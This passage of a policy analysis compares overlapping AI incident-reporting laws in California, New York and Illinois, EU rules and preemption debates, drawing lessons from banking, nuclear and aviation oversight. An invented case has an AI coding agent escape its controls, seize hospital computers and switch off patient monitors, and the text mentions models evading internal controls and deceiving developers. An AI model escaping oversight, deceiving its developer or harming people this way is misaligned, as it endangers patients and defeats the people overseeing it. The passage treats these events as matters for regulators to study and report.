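OpenAI later asked California to strengthen its law. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, it proposed requiring developers to monitor models in training or testing for conduct that could get past another company's security and expose its confidential information. This description fits the Hugging Face attack, but apparently not an attack on the developer's own servers. OpenAI also wants stronger protections against models that evade internal controls, but these would not notify an overseer when they fail.

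California's government published broader recommendations in November. They would expand incident reporting, require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and let the state order an emergency shutdown. The proposals are not yet law. Hadfield was one of the four outside experts who advised on them. Independent testers who worked with a developer during training might see warnings like those of May and June before anyone outside was harmed. The state would learn of those warnings in time only if testers had to report them even while unsure what they meant.

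## Overlapping reporting duties in the United States: information gained and cost

California's proposals would strengthen a law that two other states have already copied. From 1 January 2027, a developer whose model causes a serious incident will have to report it under three state laws, and often to the European Commission too. Incident reporting is the part of frontier AI oversight where the most bodies ask the same company the same questions, so it is a good place to find out how much overseers learn from each extra report.

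### Three laws from one template

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Center Forward (2026). New York's governor had signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. The two states had differed markedly on definitions, obligations and penalties, but the amendment, signed in March 2026, aligned New York's law with California's, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*. Illinois followed in July with Senate Bill 315 (SB 315). Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, thinks the three states coordinated their laws intentionally.

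*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, treats transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting as the core of all three laws. The table below follows the text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's amending bill (2026), and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

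| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report incidents | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations | Same, if the model is developed, deployed or operating in New York | Same as California |
| Who has further duties | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Same | Same |
| What triggers a report | Death or injury from loss of control or from tampering with or theft of a model; harm from a catastrophic risk; deception of the developer that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Same | Same |
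| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after determining, or having facts to reasonably believe, that an incident occurred | 72 hours after having facts to reasonably believe it |
| If death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours, to any appropriate authority | Same | Same |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office within the Department of Financial Services | The state's emergency management agency and its attorney general |
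| Internal use | Summaries of risk assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Same, but the office must agree to another schedule | Much as in California |
| Outside audits | Not required | Not required | Yearly from 2028 |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from 2028 |

All three laws define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage in a single incident. Because the definition is the same, a developer has no duty to report an event in New York or Illinois if it falls outside California's law, unless officials there interpret the wording differently. The New York and Illinois laws therefore add little coverage of incidents.

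New York and Illinois add more information through the duties that California left out. Both will require large developers to register and will publish a list of those that have. A privately held developer must name everyone who owns at least 5% of it, and every developer must give the state a contact person. Overseers will learn which companies to ask for information, but not which models those companies have.

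Illinois's audits should reveal the most. Each year a large developer must hire an auditor in which it has no financial interest and give the auditor all the materials reasonably needed, without redactions. The developer may forbid the auditor from copying documents or removing them from the building. The auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially followed the law and its own safety framework, and assesses its internal controls. The developer must publish the report, with redactions to protect matters such as trade secrets and security, and send the redacted version to the state.

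California and New York officials can read the published audit report without requesting their own audit. An audit can also show that a developer ignored its own rules, which the other filings are unlikely to reveal. The auditor must check compliance but does not have to test the model, so a developer that follows a weak framework could pass.

### One incident and seven reports

Suppose that on Monday 1 March 2027 a San Francisco developer discovers that one of its internal coding agents has escaped its controls. The agent has taken over a hospital group's computers for their computing power and switched off patient monitors in Chicago and Lyon. Several patients are seriously injured and others are still in danger. The agent runs on a model that the company already sells in New York and the EU. All three state laws apply because the loss of control has caused bodily injury.

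The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office. The EU's code of practice, which developers sign voluntarily, adds deadlines for a first report:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment

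The break-in would probably put this incident in the five-day group, or the two-day group if the damage to the hospitals' systems is irreversible. Under the code, the developer should also send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. This example assumes the developer resolves the incident in less than four weeks.

| Due | Recipient | Required facts that earlier reports need not contain |
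|---|---|---|
| 2 March | An appropriate authority, such as the FBI | That patients are in immediate danger |
| 4 March | New York's office | The date, why the event qualifies, a short description, and whether internal use was involved |
| 4 March | Illinois's emergency management agency | None |
| 4 March | Illinois's attorney general | None |
| 6 March | AI Office, first report | Who was harmed, the chain of events, the model involved and the developer's response |
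| 16 March | California's Office of Emergency Services | None |
| Within 60 days of resolution | AI Office, final report | The root cause, including any safeguards that failed |

That makes seven reports, or eight if a French authority also needs one. Four go to state offices, and the developer could send nearly the same page to all of them. California's would arrive twelve days after the others, when engineers may understand the incident better, but SB 53 doesn't require any more detail. All three states let a developer amend its report but don't require it. American overseers could therefore receive four state reports and still not learn why the agent escaped, unless they investigated or the AI Office told them.

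The extra copies are still somewhat useful. Illinois's emergency agency could warn other hospitals in Chicago. New York's office is part of a financial regulator, whose staff may know which banks use the same model. All three states also require the offices that receive developers' reports to review them, so one office may ask a question that the others overlook.

Overseers would learn more if incident reports were more detailed than if more states received the same reports. The New York State Senate gave the new office power to consider further reporting requirements, including post-incident information. If the office required a root-cause report, New York would get information that neither California nor Illinois now asks for. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* mentions similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, but if those states copied the existing incident form, more recipients would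 get the same information.

The European reports are the most informative in this example, but developers can dispute whether they have to file them. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, by the legal think tank LawAI, warns that the duty depends on one definition whose scope is uncertain. It suggests that this uncertainty may partly explain why OpenAI did not report one of its agents' incidents in May 2026. The duty to report is much clearer in the invented case because patients were injured. If the agent had broken into the hospitals' computers without harming anyone, the developer might have filed no report under any of the four regimes.

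### Which offices may pass a report on

Illinois officials, like those in California, may share incident reports with other parts of their state government and with the federal government, but neither law names other states or foreign governments as recipients. Officials must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security before sharing a report.

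New York's office may share with "other governmental entities", which seems broad enough to include California, Illinois and possibly the European Union. It may also share summaries of internal-use risk, which the sharing clauses in California and Illinois do not mention. In the invented case, New York could send its report to California on 4 March, well before California's copy was due. If California later learned something new, its statute would clearly allow it to tell the federal government, but would not clearly allow it to tell New York.

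The AI Office would need a confidentiality agreement before sending its more detailed reports to an American authority. The FBI would follow its own rules on a criminal investigation. Seven reports could therefore leave the facts about one incident divided among several offices. New York would be best placed to bring them together, but its law does not require it to do so.

Other overseers will eventually learn a little from the states' public incident reports. California must produce one every year from January 2027, New York from 2028 and Illinois from 2029 at the latest. The reports will be anonymised and will combine several incidents, so they could show a trend but would seldom help anyone respond to a particular flaw.

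SB 53 may have another gap, because it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. If a federal testing agreement counted as such a contract and barred a developer from revealing certain findings, the developer could argue that California was not entitled to them. It is unclear whether any existing agreement does this, since the full terms are mostly not public.

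### Clauses that accept a federal report

All three states planned for a federal reporting system. Each lets its officials designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least roughly as strict as the state's own. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal rules, and if it breaks them, it also breaks state law. But the states would receive very different amounts of information under these clauses.

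In California, a developer that chose the federal route would not have to send the state its incident reports. It would still have to send summaries of risk from internal use, because a different section of the law covers them. The state would have to rely on federal officials for the incident reports, or learn of incidents from whistleblowers and the public.

New York requires developers to send the state a copy of any federal incident report when they file it. This adds almost no work for the developer, and it keeps the state's office informed even if the federal agency does nothing with the report.

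Illinois sets the strictest conditions for accepting compliance with federal rules in place of its own. The federal rules must address catastrophic risk in a substantially equivalent way and require independent audits. If they do, a developer that meets them can satisfy the whole Illinois law, including the duty to report on internal use. Illinois would then lose the most information of the three states, unless the federal rules provided for sharing it with the state.

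None of these clauses accepts a report made to another state or to the AI Office. New York, California and the earlier text from the Illinois General Assembly all make their duties additional to those under other laws. But the laws don't prevent the offices from agreeing on a common form. Ziosi argues in *Trust but Verify* (2026) that California's choices in implementing SB 53 will affect AI governance well beyond the state. A California form that New York and Illinois also accepted would be one of the simplest ways to reduce the work.

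### The dispute over preemption

Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, would be a more drastic solution. In the summer of 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ban on state AI laws, and supporters later withdrew a second attempt (Commonplace, *The Patchwork Myth*). In Executive Order 14365, issued in December 2025, President Trump directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws that are more than "minimally burdensome". He also threatened to withhold broadband money and other grants from states that have such laws.

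Six months later, the White House had given no sign of suing a state or withholding money under the order, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump tried to block states from regulating AI* (2026). But an order can discourage states without being enforced. In Utah, the White House opposed HB 286, a Republican legislator's bill to make frontier developers publish safety plans, and it did not become law. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) counted 29 states with new AI laws by July, down from 39 a year earlier. The number of laws fell much less, from 121 to 109. Brennen found no simple link to party control or to how much broadband money a state had at stake, so the order's effect is hard to separate from ordinary variation.

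Developers and their allies argue that a company selling the same model in every state needs one set of rules. Adam Thierer pointed out to Congress that it had already overridden state rules in aviation, railways, and food and drug safety (*Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*). OpenAI accepts much of what the states require but wants it in federal law. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) describes OpenAI's June proposal as "reverse federalism", in which Congress would adopt rules from the three state laws and then preempt the states. OpenAI also wanted CAISI to become the government's leading institution for the work.

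State legislators from both parties have kept introducing bills, and some Republicans have disagreed with the president on this. Not all of the legislators object to federal rules, since the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would allow a federal equivalent. But many object to giving up their own laws before Congress has replaced them. Civil liberties and consumer groups told the press that a ban on state regulation would be a gift to companies that already face little oversight. EPIC, a privacy group, contends that neither a president nor an agency can override a state's AI law, which would leave the decision to Congress.

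Congress has several proposals for how federal law should treat state AI laws. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. According to ArcaMax, it would preempt state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, but only for three years. Section 9(b) of another House bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), addresses how federal and state law relate. An outline of 19 November 2026 proposed floor preemption, under which Congress would set a minimum and states could keep stricter laws.

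### What overseers would learn under each version

If Congress preempted the state laws without replacing them, American overseers would lose their main compulsory source of incident reports, along with the internal-use summaries and Illinois's audits. CAISI could still test models that developers chose to share. The AI Office would still receive European reports, so European regulators might know more than American ones about an accident at a company in San Francisco.

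The Great American AI Act would replace much of what it removed. LawAI explains that the draft would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI, move it out of NIST and have it administer federal transparency and incident-reporting duties. CAISI could also set up a system of outside audits. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds that the federal requirements closely resemble those of the three states.

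CAISI's analysts would then have both incident reports and test results. In the invented case, someone who had tested the escaped agent's model could read the report the day it arrived and might recognise the flaw, which officials in the three states would be less likely to do. But if the White House told CAISI to set the report aside, no state would have its own copy. This is a serious risk, given how much political control the centre has already come under.

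The draft's wording also leaves it unclear what the states would lose. A duty to report that a model has injured hospital patients seems to regulate the consequences of using it. A duty to assess an unreleased model's risks looks much more like regulation of development. States might therefore keep their incident reports but lose information about internal use, for which they have the fewest other sources. Courts could take much of the three years to decide.

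Floor preemption would preserve the most information. If Congress required incident reports within 72 hours but no audits, Illinois could keep its audits and New York could demand a root-cause report. California's slower deadline would probably give way to the federal one. Developers would still face several regimes and might have to argue in court over which state rules were stricter, since a longer report due later is not clearly stricter or weaker than a short one due at once.

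One way to judge the FRONTIER Act, or any other federal bill, is whether states could still demand reports or at least receive copies. A single federal report with automatic copies to state offices, on New York's model, would keep most of the benefit of having several readers and remove most of the repeated paperwork. However, states would lose the power to ask new questions, and federal officials might resist sharing sensitive details with them. For incident reports alone, this arrangement still seems better than four separate state filings or a single report that only the federal government receives.

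### What the overlap costs

Nobody appears to have published measured hours or costs for complying with any of the three frontier laws, although SB 53 has been in force for almost a year. New York's and Illinois's laws have not yet taken effect, so developers could not yet have measured the cost of complying with all three at once.

The largest figure in the debate comes from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, which estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion. The estimate rests on the group's own assumptions and covers state AI laws generally, with no separate cost for reporting an incident to California, New York and Illinois. It also measures federal savings, not developers' compliance costs. In December, CCIA released a survey of state AI regulation. *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial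 Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026) presented the survey as evidence that interest in regulation was growing in both parties.

Counts of state bills also exaggerate the burden. The White House's former AI adviser, David Sacks, cited 1,200 bills as a sign that the states were going in 50 directions. Commonplace, a conservative magazine, replied that most bills fail and most of those that pass do not regulate companies. Of the 276 AI-related laws that states enacted from 2023 to 2025, only 33 regulated how private businesses develop or use AI. Many of the rest paid for research, set up committees or dealt with government employees. Even those 33 laws have little to do with frontier reporting. For example, Thierer quotes the Colorado governor's complaint about a "complex compliance regime for all developers and deployers", but the governor was describing a broader state law that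 also covered businesses using AI.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a developer spends 40 hours on its first state report of an incident and five hours adapting it for each of the other three offices. The overlap takes 15 hours, or $15,000 at $1,000 an hour. With ten such incidents a year, the total would be $150,000, which is 0.03% of $500 million, the revenue above which a developer counts as large. Even if the true figure were ten times higher, the overlap would not be a major expense for a company of that size. Smaller developers of frontier models must also report incidents, and the overlap would be a greater burden for them.

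The quarterly summaries would repeat more often. If all five major American developers filed every three months in all three states, the offices would receive 60 summaries a year, based on perhaps 20 different assessments. Sending the summaries takes little effort, but few experts can judge them, so having three states read the same assessments may be the most wasteful part of the overlap.

A count of hours leaves out some of the burden. On 3 March, the engineers who best understand the escaped agent may be trying to stop it while lawyers ask them to check three forms. The attorneys general of three states could also interpret the same definition differently, and a developer might then follow the strictest interpretation everywhere. That would raise its costs but also give overseers more reports.

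Most of the remaining work would continue under a single equivalent federal law. A developer would still have to write a safety framework, assess its models, detect incidents and perhaps pay for an audit. The California Legislature found that major developers were already writing safety frameworks voluntarily. Preemption would mainly spare developers duplicate filings and conflicting interpretations, unless the federal rules were also weaker.

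The first official figures will probably cover the states' costs. New York and Illinois plan to charge large developers a share of the cost of administering the laws, so their budgets should show what each office spends. Developers' costs will be harder to establish, because the companies keep the time records and those that want preemption have a reason to report high numbers.

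## What banking, nuclear and aviation oversight show about overlapping regulators

Nobody has yet measured how much overseers of frontier AI learn when several of them watch the same developers, or what drawbacks the overlap has. In banking, nuclear power and aviation, several regulators have overseen the same companies for decades, and some of the effects are documented.

### Federal and state examiners at the same bank

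An American bank can get its charter, or licence to operate, from the federal government or from a state. A state banking department and a federal agency both supervise each state-chartered bank. The federal agency is either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures customers' deposits. Examiners visit the bank, read its documents, review its loans and question its managers. They then rate it from 1 (best) to 5. The rating is known as CAMELS after its six components: capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. A bad rating can raise the bank's insurance premium or hinder a merger.

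Simply comparing federal and state supervisors' ratings would be misleading, because banks can choose who supervises them. For example, the mortgage lender Countrywide moved to another federal regulator in 2007 after its existing ones became more critical of its business. A 1994 law gave researchers a way around this problem. To spare banks two examinations in the same year, it led federal and state supervisors to take turns examining them, usually every 12 or 18 months. Because the schedule determines who examines a bank next, the bank's health should be about the same, on average, whichever supervisor's turn it is.

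*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) used this rotation to compare how the two supervisors rated the same banks, and found that federal supervisors were systematically tougher. A 2013 draft by Agarwal and colleagues, covering 1996 to 2010, attributes 62% of all downgrades to federal supervisors, and 69% of downgrades to a rating of 3 or worse. State supervisors partly reversed this by upgrading banks more often. Ratings seldom changed, so the gap was modest at any one examination. Federal examinations typically produced about seven more downgrades than upgrades per 100 banks, and the state examinations that followed produced about five more upgrades than downgrades.

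The supervisor also affected what banks reported about themselves. When a federal agency was in charge, banks reported more overdue loans, more capital and lower profits. The differences were small, but some appeared in the two quarters before the federal examiners arrived, which suggests that banks were preparing for a stricter examination.

Agarwal and colleagues tested three explanations for the state supervisors' leniency. The best supported was concern for the local economy. When a state's unemployment rose by one standard deviation, the gap between its ratings and the federal ones grew by about 50%. Lack of resources also mattered, since states that spent more on training and had more experienced examiners gave ratings closer to the federal ones. The third explanation was that banks had captured their state supervisors, for example by offering examiners jobs. They had named capture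 as part of the explanation in an earlier version, but found no support for it in the later draft. States whose examiners more often moved into finance were tougher.

The Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS 2012) objected strongly to the first draft of Agarwal and colleagues' paper. It pointed out that federal and state examiners often take part in each other's examinations and discuss the rating beforehand, so nobody can attribute a rating to one side alone. But such discussions should have brought federal and state ratings closer together, and a gap remained. Agarwal and colleagues got the same result when they left out the larger banks that the FDIC and the states usually examine jointly.

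CSBS argued more convincingly that the harsher rating is not necessarily the right one. State examiners may know about local conditions that a federal agency overlooks. Still, the disagreements were informative, because banks that federal supervisors had treated more harshly than state supervisors were more likely to get into serious trouble later. A gap one standard deviation larger was associated with a likelihood about 40% higher. Agarwal and colleagues concede that they cannot prove state supervisors' leniency caused the trouble.

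A rating therefore depends partly on who gives it. Someone who saw only the state ratings would have thought these banks were sounder than federal examiners did. More state ratings would not have revealed the difference, but a second supervisor's ratings did, even where nobody could say who was right.

Supervisors can also mean different things by the same number. In November 2008 the FDIC was deciding whether to help rescue Citigroup. The bank's main supervisor, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, had rated its liquidity (its ability to meet demands for cash) a middling 3, although the agency was close to having to shut Citigroup's national banks. According to minutes that CSBS quotes, the FDIC's chair, Sheila Bair, asked how this could be, and the comptroller replied that the rating anticipated the bank's condition after the rescue. Bair answered that the FDIC did not rate banks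 that way. Anyone who didn't know that the 3 assumed a rescue would have badly misjudged the danger.

Having federal and state supervisors take turns was cheaper than having both oversee a bank in every period, as they had before. But after the rotation began, ratings became more lenient and banks reported fewer bad loans than similar banks whose supervision had not changed. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to the tougher supervisor visiting less often, assuming that its view had prevailed when both were present.

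Much of this could apply to frontier AI. California's officials might be reluctant to find fault with developers that employ many people in the state, and a testing institute without enough specialists might assess models too favourably. If CAISI and UK AISI each tested every second model, they would save staff time but could no longer compare their results on the same model. Agarwal and colleagues recommend that Europe's bank supervisors agree on tripwires, or conditions under which a more distant supervisor steps in. AI overseers could do something similar by requiring a second test whenever the first result is close to a dangerous threshold.

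The study would be almost impossible to repeat for AI. It needed many similar banks, a rating scale that stayed the same for years, and examiners with a legal right to inspect the banks' records. There are only a few frontier developers, and testers still disagree about how to measure a model's abilities. A bank also changes little in the year between one examiner's visit and the next, whereas a developer may replace its leading model several times in that period.

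### What overlap costs companies

Overlap can also be expensive for regulated companies. Kalmenovitz, Lowry and Volkova (2025), in *Regulatory Fragmentation*, measured overlap for American companies using the Federal Register, the US government's daily journal. They used software to sort everything that federal agencies published there from 1994 to 2019 into 100 topics, then counted how many words on each topic came from each agency.

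A topic's fragmentation score is 1 minus the sum of the squares of each agency's share of the words on that topic. A topic that only one agency writes about scores 0. If two agencies each write half, it scores 0.5, but if one writes 95% and the other 5%, it scores about 0.1. To find a company's exposure, Kalmenovitz and colleagues weighted these scores by how much of the company's annual report dealt with each topic. A company that wrote half its report about a topic scoring 0.9 and half about one scoring 0.3 would have an exposure of 0.6.

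Across 60,573 annual observations of companies, greater exposure to overlapping regulators was associated with higher overhead costs, lower productivity, lower profits and slower growth. It was also associated with fewer new companies entering an industry and more small ones leaving. The effects on a typical company were not large. In a 2022 draft, Kalmenovitz and colleagues found that when exposure rose by one standard deviation, overhead costs rose the next year by about 4% of a standard deviation and productivity fell by about 3% of a standard deviation.

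The effect on overhead costs was about a fifth weaker for companies that mostly dealt with topics on which agencies wrote their documents jointly. Kalmenovitz and colleagues conclude that conflicting requirements cost companies more than repeated ones. For example, a factory that reports its pollution to two agencies has more work if they demand different units or methods than if it can send both the same figures. The incident reporting requirements in California, New York and Illinois are mostly of the repeated, less costly kind, since the three laws share their definitions.

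The study does not measure what regulators know. If a second agency discovered a dangerous product that the first had missed, the company's bill for fixing it would count as a cost, but the discovery would not appear in the results. Kalmenovitz and colleagues warn against using their findings to judge whether federal regulation works.

Two of their other findings concern the agencies. Companies with more exposure spent less on lobbying, perhaps because they were less sure whom to lobby. This gives some support to the idea that several overseers are harder to capture than one. Agency staff were also more likely to be promoted when their agency was more active, particularly on topics outside its main expertise. Some overlap may therefore exist because it helps officials' careers, whether or not a second agency was needed.

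The costs may be quite different in frontier AI. The companies in the study were publicly traded and came from every industry, so an average across them is weak evidence about five very large developers. The measure also covers only federal agencies, while much of the overlap in AI oversight is between states or between countries.

### Two inspectorates in the same nuclear plants

Two bodies that inspect European nuclear plants reduced their duplicated work without merging. The European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) both check that nobody diverts civil uranium or plutonium to make weapons, Euratom under a European treaty and the IAEA under the global treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. In the 1970s they agreed to cooperate in the European countries without nuclear weapons. At some plants, IAEA inspectors watched Euratom's inspectors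 work, and at others the two formed joint teams.

*Safeguards in the European Union* (1995), by the IAEA officials Thorstensen and Chitumbo, gives examples of the waste caused when the IAEA and Euratom duplicated each other's work. In 1990 the IAEA took more than 300 samples of nuclear material for its laboratories, and Euratom presumably took at least as many, when about 300 between them would have been enough. Each was also developing its own video surveillance system. The two organisations had agreed to avoid unnecessary duplication, so the complaint was partly that they were not keeping to their agreement.

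In April 1992 the International Atomic Energy Agency and Euratom signed a "New Partnership Approach". Its best-known principle was "one job, one person", which meant one inspector from either organisation could do a task that had previously required one from each. They would also share laboratories, train inspectors together, use the same instruments and replace some visits with automatic equipment.

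The IAEA's director general, Hans Blix, insisted that this must not amount to handing its work over to Euratom. The IAEA still had to receive all the information it needed and reach its own conclusions. At ordinary reactors, for example, Euratom's staff could install and remove the surveillance units, but the units were sealed, and a device in each confirmed where it had been. Staff from both organisations then reviewed the results together in Luxembourg. The IAEA could therefore use equipment that Euratom's staff had handled without relying on their account of what it showed.

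Thorstensen and Chitumbo give the following figures for the IAEA's inspection effort. One day of work by one inspector counts as one inspection day.

| Where | Inspection days a year before | Inspection days a year after | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First plant making mixed uranium and plutonium fuel | About 650 | 330 | Inspectors gave up a laborious method of tracking material; the plant was also not fully operating |
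| Second plant making mixed fuel | About 410 | 290 in 1993, with 150 expected later | Usually one IAEA inspector at interim visits; equipment was due to replace constant presence |
| German plant making uranium fuel | 450 | 65 | Fewer visits, with one inspector at interim visits |
| All the European countries under the agreement | About 3,000 | About 1,200 | The new approach, and the closure of two large plants |

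The closures account for an unknown part of the overall fall. The figures also leave out Euratom's inspectors, so some of the work may have moved to them. Thorstensen and Chitumbo maintain that the inspections still met the IAEA's criteria, but nobody tested whether the inspectors were still as likely to notice missing plutonium. This is good evidence that two overseers can share work and still reach separate conclusions, but weaker evidence that they lost no knowledge by doing so.

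The savings probably improved what the IAEA knew elsewhere, because it could send inspectors to the newly independent states of the former Soviet Union. Cooperation in Europe also continued. According to World Nuclear News' *Blanket EU nuclear safeguards deal* (2010), most EU countries later moved to simpler inspection routines. Olli Heinonen of the IAEA said these would reduce the inspection burden while still letting the agency conclude that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use.

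A faulty shared camera can mislead both organisations at once, a risk that Sagan's work on redundancy would predict. The quality checks were there partly for this reason. Two AI institutes that shared a test would need a similar check, such as occasionally rerunning part of it with different software.

CAISI and UK AISI could borrow much from this arrangement. One could run an expensive test and give the other the complete, unedited records, and each could then write its own assessment. They would need an equivalent of the seals, such as a way to prove that the model in the records is the one the developer plans to release.

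Nuclear inspectors have some advantages over AI testers. An operator declares how much material it has, and inspectors can measure whether some is missing. AI testers have nothing comparable to check, because nobody can write a complete list of what a new model can do. Nuclear plants also change slowly enough that three interim visits and one full inventory a year were sufficient for ordinary reactors. Nor do nuclear inspectors depend on the operator's goodwill. The safeguards agreement, as reproduced by Likumi.lv, describes a European system that includes sanctions and inspections by Community officials. Neither CAISI nor UK AISI has a comparable right to enter a developer's offices.

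### Many approvals of one aircraft

Aviation regulators rely on one another much more. Under agreements between governments, the authority in the country where a company designs an aircraft normally does most of the certification. Other authorities may ask questions and check particular points, but they accept many of its findings without repeating the tests. For Boeing's aircraft, that authority is the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had long been the most influential aviation regulator.

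The FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017. According to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), the aircraft's engines differed in size and position from those of earlier 737s, so Boeing added an automatic flight-control system called MCAS to make the MAX handle like them. One MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, about 12 minutes after take-off, and another crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, about six minutes after take-off. The crashes killed 346 people, and investigators of both were interested in MCAS.

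Foreign authorities that accepted the aircraft had trusted that the FAA understood MCAS and had examined it properly. After the crashes, the FAA set up a Joint Authorities Technical Review to look at how it had approved the system. According to Bellamy (2019), the review included specialists from the FAA, NASA and the aviation authorities of Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, Europe, Indonesia, Japan, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates.

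Reviewers of the 737 MAX's certification found that the FAA's trust in Boeing had been misplaced. *FAA failed to properly review 737 MAX jet anti-stall system* (Shepardson and Freed, 2019) reports that the documents submitted to the FAA did not evaluate MCAS, the anti-stall system, as a complete and integrated function. AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019) adds that the FAA knew too little about the system, and was too little involved, to judge whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate. PBS's *Regulators fault both Boeing, FAA in certifying 737 MAX* (2019) reports that the review also found Boeing had withheld key information from regulators and pilots.

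The FAA had authorised certain Boeing employees to approve design changes on its behalf, and the reviewers found signs that Boeing had put "undue pressures" on some of them, as Insurance Journal's *Global Safety Regulators Fault U.S., ‘Undue Pressure’ from Boeing for 737 Max* (2019) reports. The FAA had also used outdated procedures, sometimes broken its own rules, and lacked the resources and expertise to examine the changes fully. AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval* describes Boeing as effectively auditing its own design.

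Where the FAA had accepted Boeing's findings about the MAX's flight controls, and other regulators had accepted the FAA's, their approvals added little to what Boeing had said about its own aircraft. An airline that saw approvals from a dozen countries might still have thought that a dozen regulators had examined the flight controls. More approvals of this kind would have made the MAX look safer without anyone learning more about MCAS.

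The episode also counts against the idea that one overseer with clear responsibility will know enough. By Kalmenovitz and colleagues' measure, aviation safety inspection was among the least fragmented topics in American federal regulation. The FAA was clearly in charge of certifying the MAX, but it did not have enough people who understood the new system.

Specialists from other authorities found serious failures in how the FAA had approved MCAS, which is encouraging for anyone who wants overseers to review one another's work. But they had a great advantage over the FAA's original staff, because they knew from two crashes which system to examine. If they had reviewed the whole aircraft in 2017, they might have missed the problem too.

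Governments that cannot test a frontier model themselves are in a similar position to the foreign authorities. If they rely on a report from CAISI or UK AISI, they need to know which of its claims come from the developer. The FAA's assessment of MCAS is also a warning about AI products that change in stages, since an overseer could approve each change without anyone testing the whole product.

Aviation regulators have advantages that AI overseers lack. They share detailed standards that change slowly, and an aircraft cannot carry passengers until an authority has certified it. A foreign authority that is dissatisfied with the manufacturer's answers can bar the aircraft from its airspace, which gives even a small country some influence over Boeing. Most governments have no such influence over a model that a developer uses only internally.

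Regulators also find out when they have made a serious mistake about an aircraft, because a crash is obvious and investigators can usually recover recordings of the flight. A faulty assessment of an AI model may go unnoticed for much longer. If the model helps a criminal break into a hospital's network, the hospital may never learn which model the criminal used, and the institute that judged the model safe would have no reason to recheck its test.
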